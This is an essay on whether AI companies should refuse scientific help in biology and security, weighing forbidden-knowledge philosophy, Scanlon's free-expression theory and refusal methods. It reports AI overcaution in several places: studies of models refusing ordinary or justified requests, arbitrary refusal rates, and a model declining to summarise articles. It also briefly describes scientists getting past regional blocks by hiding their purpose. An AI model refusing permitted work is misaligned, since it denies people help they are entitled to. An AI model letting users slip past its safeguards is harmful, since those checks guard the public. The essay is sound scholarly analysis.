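# Should Some Scientific Questions Be Off-Limits to AI Assistance?

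## What does it mean to put a scientific question off-limits to AI?

AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT help scientists read the literature, plan experiments and analyze data. The companies that make them withhold some of that help, especially in biology and computer security, where an answer that helps a researcher might be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Whether they should is a new form of an old question in the philosophy of science about *forbidden knowledge*, meaning knowledge that people consider wrong to seek, share or use because of how it is obtained or the effects it would have.

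McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had found a researcher outside the United States using its AI system, Claude, to study how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals and cause severe illness. It was one of five biology cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026. The users were working scientists, but they had got around regional blocks and obscured the purpose of their research. Anthropic conceded that it could not be certain whether they intended harm.

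The virologist's work could be limited in several ways. A safety rule could bar one method, such as deliberately producing strains that spread more easily, but still let the virologist compare samples from infected animals. A moratorium could temporarily stop research on the question itself. A funding agency could reject the grant, or a journal could decline to publish the result. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) recounts well-known precedents for the moratorium and the journal's refusal. In the 1975 Asilomar moratorium, scientists suspended some of their own work on recombinant DNA, and in 2003 a group of leading journals stated that an editor may sometimes conclude that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs the benefit. An AI company that refuses to help takes away an assistant but doesn't restrict the method, the question, the funding or publication.

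### Forbidden knowledge

Kempner and colleagues review a literature that describes two main kinds of forbidden knowledge. One is knowledge that people can get only by wrongful means, such as experiments on human beings who have not consented. The objection is to the method, so it no longer applies if someone finds an ethical way to get the same result. Silk (2019), in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, mentions a borderline case in which researchers trying to learn more about Alzheimer's disease have grown lumps of human brain tissue that produce waves like those of premature babies. Critics worry that such tissue could become sentient, but nobody objects to knowing more about the disease.

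The other kind is knowledge that is dangerous in itself, even if it was obtained ethically. The oldest version of this idea was religious and concerned powers that belong to God alone. Sinsheimer (1978), in *The Presumptions of Science*, gave it a secular form. He preferred the word "inopportune" to "forbidden" and asked whether some knowledge, at a given stage of a society's development, could harm human welfare and even stop the further growth of knowledge. He compared this to an embryo, whose genes must become active in the right order to avoid disaster. His thesis is milder than it first looks, because knowledge that comes too early for one society may be harmless to a later one with better defenses. But someone would still have to judge the right order, which would be difficult.

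People can object to bird flu research both for its method and for its answer. A laboratory that breeds a more contagious strain endangers bystanders who never agreed to the risk. Publishing what makes the strain contagious could be dangerous even if the laboratory work was safe. Objections to AI help mostly concern the danger of the answer, because asking a model a question injures nobody. One exception is help in planning an unethical experiment. The case for refusing therefore depends heavily on a forecast of what people would do with the answer.

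In *Reframing the question of forbidden knowledge for modern science*, Deborah Johnson criticizes forecasts of this sort. She argues that the traditional idea of forbidden knowledge presumes an all-knowing authority that can tell which knowledge to keep from us, whereas humans decide with partial knowledge. She also rejects the view that science is a disinterested search for truth, which has been the basis of its claim to freedom. Somebody always chooses which knowledge to produce, she argues, and those choices express values. Johnson concludes that debates about forbidding lines of inquiry distract from the more important question of who decides what science produces, and how.

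The point about partial knowledge is sound, but it does not by itself favor openness, because a decision to publish, or to answer the virologist, also rests on a guess about consequences. Given Johnson's argument, neither side can confidently treat its own guess as the neutral starting point.

### What scientists already avoid

Scientists put questions off-limits to themselves long before AI companies did. In 2002 and 2003, Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 academic researchers from highly ranked American departments about knowledge too "taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce". She and her colleagues had approached 95 people. The 41 included microbiologists, neuroscientists, sociologists, industrial psychologists, drug and alcohol researchers, and one computer scientist.

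Most of those interviewed believed in open inquiry but could name whole areas that they thought people in their field could not or should not study. About half felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban on federal funding for most embryonic stem cell research, and even more felt constrained by unspoken rules, according to CBS News' *Scientific Method*, a report on the first results. Some 42 percent described public censure of their own work, as Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?* notes. The constraint they cited most often was the mere expectation of trouble. They had learned what could cause trouble from stories about colleagues, some famous (Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the book *The Bell Curve*) and some known only within a department.

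One alcohol researcher told Kempner that trials of controlled drinking, in which alcoholics learn to drink moderately, were ordinary science in other countries but "hardly ever done anymore" in the United States. A colleague had lost state funding for such a study and left the field.

The interviews ended with four questions about attitudes, two of which correspond to the two kinds of forbidden knowledge. Of the 41 researchers, 36 agreed that a journal editor should reject a paper whose data came from unethical methods. Only two agreed that an editor should reject a paper because its results would clash with social norms. Scientists in this sample accepted limits on methods but resisted them on findings, at least where the harm was offense to social norms. Kempner did not ask about findings that could help someone kill people, and 41 interviews from two decades ago are weak statistical evidence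 in any case. The mechanism is the more durable result, and later work is consistent with it. Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023) is an interview with the behavioral scientist Cory Clark, who with 38 co-authors concluded that scientists themselves often drive censorship in science, out of self-protection, kindness to peers and concern for society.

### Dual use and related terms

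*Dual-use research* is research whose results could be used for both good and harm. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where a skill that lets a security team find and fix a software flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company blocks most such work on its public models.

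*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or enhanced property, such as easier spread between mammals. Much of it is dual-use, because the same experiment might help scientists foresee a pandemic or help someone cause one. Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, according to a news story carried by WDBO. Our virologist's question doesn't have to involve gain of function. A study of how viruses in nature have already adapted to mammals does not alter any organism, though its findings could guide someone who wanted to alter one.

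An *information hazard*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information is true, this risk is different from that of error or propaganda. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI help than with the other means they have. A fact can be a serious information hazard, but if it is in every textbook, an AI system that repeats it gives almost no uplift.

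### Four ways to withhold help

The oldest technique is trained refusal. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples in which the preferred reply to a hazardous request is to decline, so that the model itself learns to refuse. Developers disagree about which requests a model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 leading models on 141 biology prompts, keeping the framing constant and varying only the level of biological risk, and found outright refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Nine of 18 models sometimes declined only in part, hedging on dual-use prompts and then giving some help. Some refusals do not come from the model itself. Nearly all the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which Weidener and Brkić interpret as a sign that standard templates are applied between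 the user and the model.

A developer can instead place a *classifier* around the model. This is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as hazardous. When the classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a biology request, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. As of August 2026, virology was among the rerouted topics, so the virologist would probably have received an answer, but from the weaker model. Anthropic deliberately made the classifier broad enough to flag some requests that are very likely harmless. A harmless request that gets flagged is called a *false positive*.

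Developers can intervene earlier by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to extract. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model for biology, did this. A related technique tries to make a finished model "unlearn" such material; Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* mentions a benchmark designed to support it. Unlike a classifier on a company's servers, removal stays with an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run beyond its maker's control. But removal also deprives vaccine researchers of the knowledge it keeps from attackers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* found that later training can undo it, though the paper judged the actual risk from Evo 2 most likely low because better biological models were already public.

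Finally, under verified access, the developer gives restricted capabilities only to people or institutions whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organization for verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits its institutional mission. Approved uses include vaccine development and public-health work, and the customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A virologist at a university would have a fair chance of approval, but one working alone would have a much smaller chance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has safeguards that limit it in risky areas, while Claude Mythos 5.2 goes to vetted organizations.

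### Three claims that the debate runs together

People who argue about AI refusals are often defending or attacking different things. At least three claims are in play:

1. Some questions should not be pursued at all, by anyone or with any tool.
2. Some questions should not be pursued with AI, though people may go on working on them by other means.
3. Some answers should reach only some people.

Closing a question to everyone requires an argument that the knowledge would do more harm than good even if only careful people had it, or that it could never be kept to them. Sinsheimer was concerned with questions of this kind, and few people would count the ordinary study of bird flu among them. Closing a question only to AI requires less pessimism about the knowledge, but it also requires that AI add something the user lacks, whether speed, scale or skill. If it adds nothing, a refusal delays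 the honest virologist and protects nobody. Restricting an answer to some people assumes that the question is worth pursuing, but requires a workable way to tell who should get the answer.

A company that offers verified access accepts the last of these claims and cannot easily hold the first. If it reroutes the public's virology questions but offers vetted laboratories its strongest model for the same work, it evidently does not think virology should be forbidden. Critics who respond by defending free inquiry are therefore arguing against a position the company does not hold, and would do better to ask whether the vetting is fair and whether it works. Defenders of the restrictions make a similar mistake when they argue only that a pandemic virus could kill millions. That is a reason to worry about the knowledge, but it does not show that an AI system's help brings anyone closer to acquiring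 it.

### Refusal and prohibition

A ban forbids an activity to everyone it covers, usually with penalties, whereas a company that refuses a question only withholds its own help. The virologist can still go to the library, ask a colleague or try another model, and the last of these may be easy. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes giving several AI systems a question about a method for removing human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, and Quick graded the best of those four above Opus 5. This was only one prompt and one grader, but it shows that someone refused by one model can still get an answer from another.

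As AI becomes a normal part of research, refusing to help with a question becomes more like banning it. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reports that scientists already use Claude to generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyze complex data, and Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a product designed for all stages of scientific work. If laboratories in neighboring fields work this way and virologists cannot, virology becomes slower and more expensive than those fields, which may put off students choosing what to study. The size of the effect depends on whether other capable models will help and whether a refused scientist can get verified access within a reasonable time. If neither happens, a refusal starts to act like the loss of a grant. By the account Kempner heard, bad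 publicity and a lack of money were enough to make the American researchers give up on controlled drinking, even though their work was legal.

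## Does refusing to answer wrong the person who asks?

A virologist who cannot get help from an AI system loses time and perhaps a project, but people can be made worse off without being wronged. The refusal wrongs the virologist only if they had some claim to the answer, or at least a claim not to have it withheld for a bad reason. The usual basis for such a claim is *epistemic autonomy*, a person's authority to decide what to believe by weighing the evidence themselves. Philosophers worked out what it implies for government censorship long before AI systems could answer scientific questions. One of the most influential attempts is T. M. Scanlon's 1972 paper *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*.

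### Scanlon's argument

Scanlon wanted a firmer explanation than John Stuart Mill's of why a state should tolerate some speech even when it causes harm that would normally justify punishment. Mill had defended free discussion largely as a way to find and correct errors. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a set of teaching notes, Mill's defense depends on whether suppression really does tend to hide the truth, and other values might outweigh it in a particular case.

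He began from the view that a government is legitimate only if its citizens could accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Autonomous people, in his modest sense of the word, see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They may take an expert's word, but they need their own reasons for thinking the expert is likely to be right. The state may still coerce them. Someone who thinks a tax is unjust and pays it to stay out of prison has lost some liberty but is still autonomous in this sense.

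People who see themselves this way could give a government many powers, including the power to punish violence. But they could not let it shield them from arguments it thinks would mislead them, because they would then be relying on its judgment in matters they claim to judge for themselves. They also could not let it outlaw all advocacy of lawbreaking, since they might need to hear that advocacy to decide whether they should obey a law.

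Scanlon called his conclusion the Millian Principle. Under it, a state may not cite either of two harms to justify a legal restriction on expression:

- the harm that people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of what someone expressed;
- the harm that people do after hearing or reading something, if it contributed only by leading them to think the act worth doing.

The principle limits the reasons a state may use to justify a restriction, so a state may restrict an act for one reason but not for another. A city may stop a march because it blocks an ambulance route, but not because its slogans might persuade people.

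Scanlon based his 1972 argument on a limit to state authority and did not claim an individual right to information. Godfrey-Smith, in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, quotes Scanlon's warning that it is "a long step" from his principle to a right never to be deprived of information one needs for a decision. Anyone who uses the argument against AI refusals has to take that step.

### Reasons and means

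As a test case, Scanlon imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anyone could make nerve gas in a kitchen, which is close to what AI companies worry about. He thought it clear that the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, just as it could with the gas. But the recipe is a form of expression, and any deaths would result from other people's decisions to use it. A theory that protected all speech whose harm depends on someone else's choice would therefore protect the recipe too.

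To avoid this, Scanlon distinguished between expression that leads people to act by pointing out what they take to be good reasons and expression that gives them "the means to do what they wanted to do anyway". A pamphlet that calls for violent revolution offers reasons. A reader who is convinced by it and then kills someone has made the author's judgment their own and bears the responsibility. The recipe makes the reader more dangerous without changing what they believe is worth doing. A state that suppresses the pamphlet is therefore deciding for its citizens what is true or right, while a state that suppresses the recipe is not. This holds even if the pamphlet is likely to cause more deaths than the recipe, which is hard to accept.

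Godfrey-Smith, who defends a version of the 1972 view, finds it notable that Scanlon needed "some footwork" to deal with the nerve gas example. The teaching notes contain a further difficulty. An adviser who tells a bank robber that a certain bank has lax security gives the robber a reason to choose that bank and also helps with the robbery. Another question in the notes is whether we really hold such an adviser less responsible than the getaway driver.

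I think the distinction between giving someone a means to act and giving them a reason to act still holds in this example, but only relative to the listener. News that a bank has lax security gives a means to someone who already intends to rob it, and gives a customer a reason to move their savings elsewhere. An AI company often cannot tell which of these people is asking.

### Four requests

A request for a working weapon recipe is like the inventor's case, with an AI system in place of the handbill. A company that refuses the request withholds the means to make a weapon, without judging what the asker should believe. If a state may suppress the recipe by law, a company may surely decline to provide it.

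A request for a statistical finding about a group is very different, because the feared harms all depend on what readers come to believe. Suppose an economist asks for help estimating the difference in average test scores between two ethnic groups, and the company declines because readers might conclude that one group deserves less. Readers might draw that false conclusion, or treat people badly because they now think it justified. Under the Millian Principle, a state could not cite either harm to justify restricting speech. There may be other grounds for declining, since Scanlon left room for laws against defamation, and Philip Kitcher has drawn on Mill to argue that scientists should sometimes refrain from such research.

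In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a magazine article and a think-tank report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. This is one user's experience and the texts were not scientific papers, but it is a clear example of a system withholding material relevant to what a citizen should think about a war. If the texts had been laboratory methods for growing a virus, a summary would have been closer to a means of growing it, because putting scattered instructions together is part of the work.

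The remaining request, for the mechanism of a disease, fits neither category well.

### Findings that nobody has used yet

When our virologist asks how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals, the answer is not an argument for doing anything. Nor is it yet a means of attack, because nobody can carry out an attack with an explanation alone. Like much of basic science, it may contribute to an attack after other people have built on it, or equally to a vaccine.

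Read literally, the Millian Principle does not protect such findings. It prevents a state from citing a harm as grounds for restricting speech only where the speech contributed *merely* by persuading someone. If a finding leads through several further discoveries to a weapon, it has contributed in another way, so a state may cite the weapon as grounds for restriction, even if the weapon is remote. Scanlon thought a state should then weigh the value of the expression against the other goods at stake, but this is an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, and the argument from autonomy adds nothing special to it.

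A more protective reading would count information as a means only if someone could use it more or less as it stands. That would cover the recipe and exclude most of virology. However, the amount of work left depends on the reader. A finding that is useless to a beginner could be all a trained team still needs, and it might become useful to the beginner too if an AI system could do the rest. So the distinction between reasons and means works for recipes and pamphlets but gives little guidance on the biology questions that scientists and AI companies argue about.

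### Why Scanlon changed his mind

Other philosophers objected to the principle on different grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, Robert Amdur argued in 1980 that autonomous citizens want exposure to every argument but also want not to be murdered by people a speaker has incited. Susan Brison asked in 1998 why autonomy should rule out interference with speech when the principle's defenders accept interference with so much else. She also argued that hate speech can undermine its targets' capacity to act autonomously.

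By 1978 Scanlon himself thought that the principle had implausible results for deceptive advertising and for the ban on television cigarette commercials, since few people feel that such laws insult their capacity to reason. He also asked why a society should accept unlimited harm from expression just because it comes about through persuasion. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls his earlier appeal to autonomy a mistake. In a passage labeled "a rant", he asks everyone to stop talking about autonomy, mainly because people use the word for several different things, including a capacity that information improves, a liberty that others should not interfere with, and responsibility for one's own beliefs.

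Scanlon's revised theory starts from people's interests in expressing themselves, in having access to information and opinion, and, as bystanders, in living in a society where others have these things. Bystanders can also have a legitimate interest in restriction, as Godfrey-Smith notes. Whether a restriction is acceptable depends on how important the interests are and on whether the power to restrict would threaten them. Scanlon still holds that governments may not suppress political speech to prevent false beliefs, because citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government with that power would plainly endanger it. A law against false advertising may pose no such danger.

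This version handles the virologist's case better, because nobody has to decide whether the answer is a reason or a means. The virologist and future patients have a strong interest in the answer, while the possible victims of an engineered outbreak have an interest in its being withheld. But the result now depends heavily on estimates and on who makes them. Godfrey-Smith resists case-by-case balancing partly because he doesn't trust the people who would be in charge of it. Joshua Cohen is more optimistic, arguing that balancing will usually favor strong protection for speech because of background facts such as the tendency of powerful people to suppress criticism. Those facts are mostly about politics, though, and help less with a question about a pathogen, because the person refusing to answer usually has no critic to silence.

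### The honest asker

Balancing also has to account for people whom a restriction burdens through no fault of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction that Jeffrey Howard brought into this debate from the ethics of war. A restriction can be fair to its intended targets, for instance because they had a duty not to say what they said, and still place too great a burden on everyone else, including an honest virologist. Frederick Schauer proposed in 1978 that speech laws should leave some harmful speech unrestricted, as a "buffer zone" that protects legitimate speakers from officials' mistakes.

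AI companies have often erred on the side of refusing harmless questions, as Anthropic did with its deliberately broad biology classifier. This could be justified if the possible harm is far worse than anything a speech law normally prevents. Searching airline passengers who have nothing to hide does not wrong them, but they would have a good complaint if the search took a month or if the airline searched only passengers from certain countries. Similarly, it is fair to ask a virologist to accept a short delay for other people's safety, but the loss of a whole project needs a much better justification.

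### Withholding an answer for the asker's own good

So far the reasons for refusing have mostly concerned harm to other people. A company might also refuse because it thinks the answer would be bad for the person asking. In a 1991 paper, Alvin Goldman introduced the term *epistemic paternalism* for interventions of this sort. His main example is a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury, such as hearsay or the defendant's past crimes. The judge does this without consulting the jurors, so that they are more likely to reach a true verdict.

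A system that refuses to provide a weapon recipe is not treating the user like a child, because the worry is that a competent adult might use the recipe, not misunderstand it. Users can more fairly complain of paternalism when a system withholds a statistic in case they misread it. El Touny suggests that companies also refuse controversial requests to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. A refusal made only for that reason protects the company but does not help the asker or the public.

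In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock argues that epistemic paternalists face a dilemma in explaining why better beliefs are valuable enough to justify interfering with a person's inquiry. If better beliefs are valuable because they improve the person's life, the interference is ordinary paternalism and open to the usual objections. If they are valuable only as knowledge, it is hard to see why that value should override the person's own way of inquiring.

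Leaving out evidence also raises a practical problem, because what evidence shows depends on what else a person knows. An AI system might leave out a weak study linking a drug to liver damage to avoid alarming most users needlessly. But a hospital pharmacist who had just seen two strange liver tests might have read that study and suspected a contaminated batch. Goldman's judge at least knows what the jury has heard, whereas an AI system knows little about a user beyond what they have typed, and a developer who writes one rule for all users knows even less. In most cases it would be better to give the answer with a warning.

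### Refusing without weighing the asker's reasons

People can also have a complaint about how a system reached its refusal. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether AI models respond to good reasons for breaking a rule. The three philosophers had a model generate 1,290 requests for help getting around rules. Some requests involved fair rules and served as a control. In the rest, either the rule was defective (its makers had no authority, its content was unjust or absurd, or officials applied it unfairly) or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The philosophers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem at once.

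Across 18 configurations, models refused 75.4 percent of requests involving a rule that did not deserve compliance. In 57.5 percent of cases, they addressed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. Pattison and colleagues regard this as a failure of moral reasoning.

These cases concern landlords, employers and governments rather than laboratories. A company could also reply that a system should be cautious when it can't check a user's story. That reply is good when a false story could lead to an epidemic, but much weaker when the request concerns an unfair housing rule. The models also refused when the request raised no separate safety or dual-use concern. The result suggests that a user's justification may not affect a model's decision, even when the model interprets it correctly.

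Some refusals seem arbitrary. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked AI models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because of the model's many refusals. On one task, the refusal rate was 89 percent when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did. No theory of dangerous knowledge would justify this difference, and the researchers could not find its cause because the safety filter gave no reason. An explanation would at least let a user supply missing context or dispute the decision.

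### Does an argument about states bind a company?

Scanlon's argument was about governments, which can punish people for what they say, whereas an AI company that refuses only withholds its own help. On a common view of internet platforms, a private company may choose what it carries, as a newspaper chooses what to print. Godfrey-Smith extends Scanlon's 1972 view from states to institutional rules and social norms, but even his version would not condemn most refusals. He understands intolerance as interference, which at its core means attempted coercion or constraint. He does not count a baker's refusal to make a cake for a gay wedding as intolerance, and a company's refusal to explain a virus would not count either.

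European human rights law similarly distinguishes between governments and companies. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority". A government that ordered AI companies to refuse a topic might therefore violate users' rights, but a company that independently chose to refuse it would not. In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a government can pressure a company informally. Godfrey-Smith opposes that kind of pressure on media companies over misinformation.

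The case for leaving companies free to refuse is weaker if only a few of them supply most research help. *Position* (2026) contrasts search engines, which show a range of sources for the user to compare, with AI systems that combine the sources into a single answer. It argues that users who treat such a system as an oracle transfer some of their epistemic agency to it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats AI companies as gatekeepers, as search engines have been, and reports refusals about historical events and public figures. Many of the refusals by DeepSeek, a Chinese system, can be understood as compliance with Chinese law. Someone who uses several independent systems could notice such gaps, but someone who relies on one might never learn of them, especially if the company didn't disclose its limits.

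In a related dispute about social media, the philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have become public forums, so their owners must be as neutral as a state. This argument may not apply to AI systems, which mostly answer people rather than carry messages between them. A better comparison may be the only pharmacist in a remote town, who may decline to sell a dangerous drug but should not turn customers away on a whim, because they have nowhere else to go. For now, a scientist refused by one AI model can usually turn to another. If a few AI companies came to be in the pharmacist's position, they would owe users a good reason for refusing and a fair chance to challenge it.

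### The human right to science

International law gives scientists a more specific claim. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and commits states to respect the freedom that scientific research requires. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the UN body that monitors the treaty, explained in *General comment No. 25* (2020) that researchers should be free from undue influence on their judgment and able to choose their aims and methods. People also have a right to participate in science as well as benefit from it, as committee member Mikel Mancisidor emphasized in a post for the Global Campus of Human Rights. The Committee extends this right to ordinary people who do "citizen science", not only professionals.

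Article 4 of the treaty allows states to restrict the right, but only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the right, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The Committee adds that restrictions must be proportionate, so a state should choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve its aim. It sets an especially demanding standard for restrictions on the content of research. A law that required a license for a few hazardous techniques would be much more likely to meet this standard than one that barred AI systems from helping with virology. The treaty also protects the right to health, which a government could cite in favor of a restriction and a vaccine researcher could cite against it.

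None of this would let the virologist sue an AI company for refusing. *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, by Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, describes the general comment as non-binding. The treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, and the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, has signed but not ratified it. The Committee does ask states to make large technology companies examine the effects of their work on human rights. If a government did so, the companies could examine their rules for verified access. A company that approves only members of recognized institutions shuts out independent researchers and amateurs, whose participation the Committee regards as part of the right. It could avoid this by also accepting individuals whose identity and project it has checked.

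## What does science lose when AI help is withheld?

Science loses something even when a refusal wrongs nobody. If our virologist gives up on a project, the people who would have built on the results also lose out, and most of them will never know it. Defenders of open science make four main arguments that this loss is large.

### Whoever closes a question might be wrong

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false are assuming that they cannot be wrong. He said the same of people who silence an opinion as harmful, since whether it is harmful is itself a matter of opinion and needs as much discussion as the opinion does. This applies to a company that blocks a virology question because it judges an answer too dangerous to give. People learn how dangerous a virus is largely by studying it, so the company may cut off the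 evidence that would show it had misjudged the danger.

People have misjudged research before. Many once found in vitro fertilization morally objectionable, and it is now ordinary medicine. If governments had banned the research in 1970, people would never have seen the healthy children who did so much to change their minds.

Mill also considered the objection that governments constantly have to act on fallible judgments, such as when they tax people or go to war. He answered that we may act on such judgments as long as others remain free to contest them. On that view, an AI company may refuse a question if outsiders can challenge the refusal and the company is willing to change its mind, but a permanent, unexplained refusal is much harder to defend.

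### Errors come to light when others can check

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described several norms that he thought governed science. Two of them were that scientists share their results and that they exempt no claim from scrutiny, which he called organized skepticism. The second depends on the first, because nobody can test a result they cannot see. In March 1989, for example, two chemists announced in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and within a few months most physicists had concluded that the claim was wrong.

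Restrictions on AI models can hinder this kind of checking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the trouble independent testers had with Claude Fable 5. When classifiers flagged a prompt, it never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a log entry separate from the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model they were grading. This made it harder for outsiders to check Fable 5's ability in biology, the very ability that led Anthropic to restrict the model.

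A few hundred vetted laboratories could probably find most of the errors in a virology paper, so checking doesn't require access for everyone. But the group would need to include people with a reason to disagree, and a company that picks its own checkers may be tempted to leave those people out.

### Nobody can foresee all the uses of a finding

In the 1960s the Brazilian pharmacologist Sérgio Ferreira studied the venom of a pit viper whose bite makes blood pressure collapse. Chemists at the drug company Squibb later modeled captopril, a pill for high blood pressure that reached the American market in 1981, on a component of the venom. Anthropic cites captopril as a case in which scientists had to isolate something toxic to develop a medicine. But the company continued to reroute questions on some subjects, including toxicology, to a weaker model, so a similar project today might get worse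 help.

Basic research has many uses that were hard to predict. Few people in the 1960s would have expected work on certain bacterial enzymes to give biologists a way to cut DNA at chosen points, which made modern biotechnology possible.

Research can also produce bad surprises. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination, and critics feared that someone might do the same with a human virus. Anyone who defends openness because research is unpredictable therefore also has to show that the good surprises outweigh the bad ones. In medicine they clearly have so far, but that record is weak evidence of how bad the worst surprise could be.

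### Defenders need much of what attackers need

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Geneticists quickly identified the strain because they had already compared the DNA of anthrax samples from many places. Without that earlier research, investigators would have had much less evidence to work with.

The case also shows how defensive knowledge can be misused. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, almost any vetting system would have approved the attacker.

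Critics of openness can also argue that the same knowledge may not help attackers and defenders equally. An attacker needs one method that works, while a vaccine maker needs a candidate, clinical trials, a factory and a way to reach millions of people. If attackers can act on a new finding first, publishing it may not help defenders in time. This is a good reason to give defenders a head start, but it also means that withholding AI help from vaccine researchers can itself be dangerous.

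### Marchant and Pope on forbidding science

Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope (2009) asked whether governments should ban lines of research by law. They would allow such bans only against the most severe and unavoidable risks, and they raised five objections to using them more often.

They argued that laws are too imprecise for a fast-moving science. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, using at least 14 different definitions of cloning. The wording proposed in five states appeared to make identical twins a crime. A California county later passed a measure on genetically modified organisms that defined DNA as a protein. The best reply is that a law can name specific things, such as a list of pathogens, and leave the drafting to scientists at an agency. Such a list is hard to misread, but it will miss anything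 its drafters didn't think to include.

A ban in one country may just move the research to another. Some prominent stem cell scientists moved to places with friendlier laws. Every country on record at the United Nations opposed cloning babies, but a proposed worldwide ban failed because they could not agree on whether to ban cloning for medical research as well. A ban can still be worth having even if some people evade it, especially if few laboratories can do the work or if a delay gives defenders time to prepare. An AI company has an advantage over a legislature because its rule applies wherever people use its model, although they can switch to a different one.

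Marchant and Pope's third objection is that research can have uses nobody foresees. One of their examples is insulin, whose discovery began with research on digestion. Some uses, though, are much easier to foresee than others. Nobody could have said where the work on bacterial enzymes would lead, but the purpose of a finished weapon design is obvious. The objection is therefore a strong argument against closing a field of basic research, but a weak one against withholding help with the last steps toward a weapon.

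Laws are also slow to change. In 1958, when scientists thought cancer-causing chemicals were rare, Congress banned food additives shown to cause cancer in people or animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals might cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not fix the law until 1996. Legislators could avoid this by having each restriction expire on a set date unless someone makes the case for it again. AI companies can change their own restrictions even faster if they want to.

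The last objection is that interest groups can capture the process. When some members of Congress attacked federal grants for research on sexuality, a conservative advocacy group had compiled the list of studies they targeted. The usual answer is that legislators are open to pressure because they are accountable to voters, who can also press them to repeal a bad law. Companies have interests too, and voters cannot remove a company's executives.

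Marchant and Pope preferred softer tools than law, including codes of conduct, limits on publication and peer pressure. Their examples of peer pressure include the unspoken rules that Kempner's interviewees described. Endorsing such rules fits poorly with their objections to law, because an unspoken rule is at least as vague as a badly written statute and nobody can vote to repeal it.

### What pathogen controls cost

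The anthrax letters led to a real-world test of legal limits on research. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A 2002 law required laboratories holding them to register and their staff to pass background checks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties outside the select agent program, which covers only the listed agents.

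In 2010 Beatrice Dias and three colleagues published a study of the 2002 law's effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, from before and after the law. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that was not a select agent.

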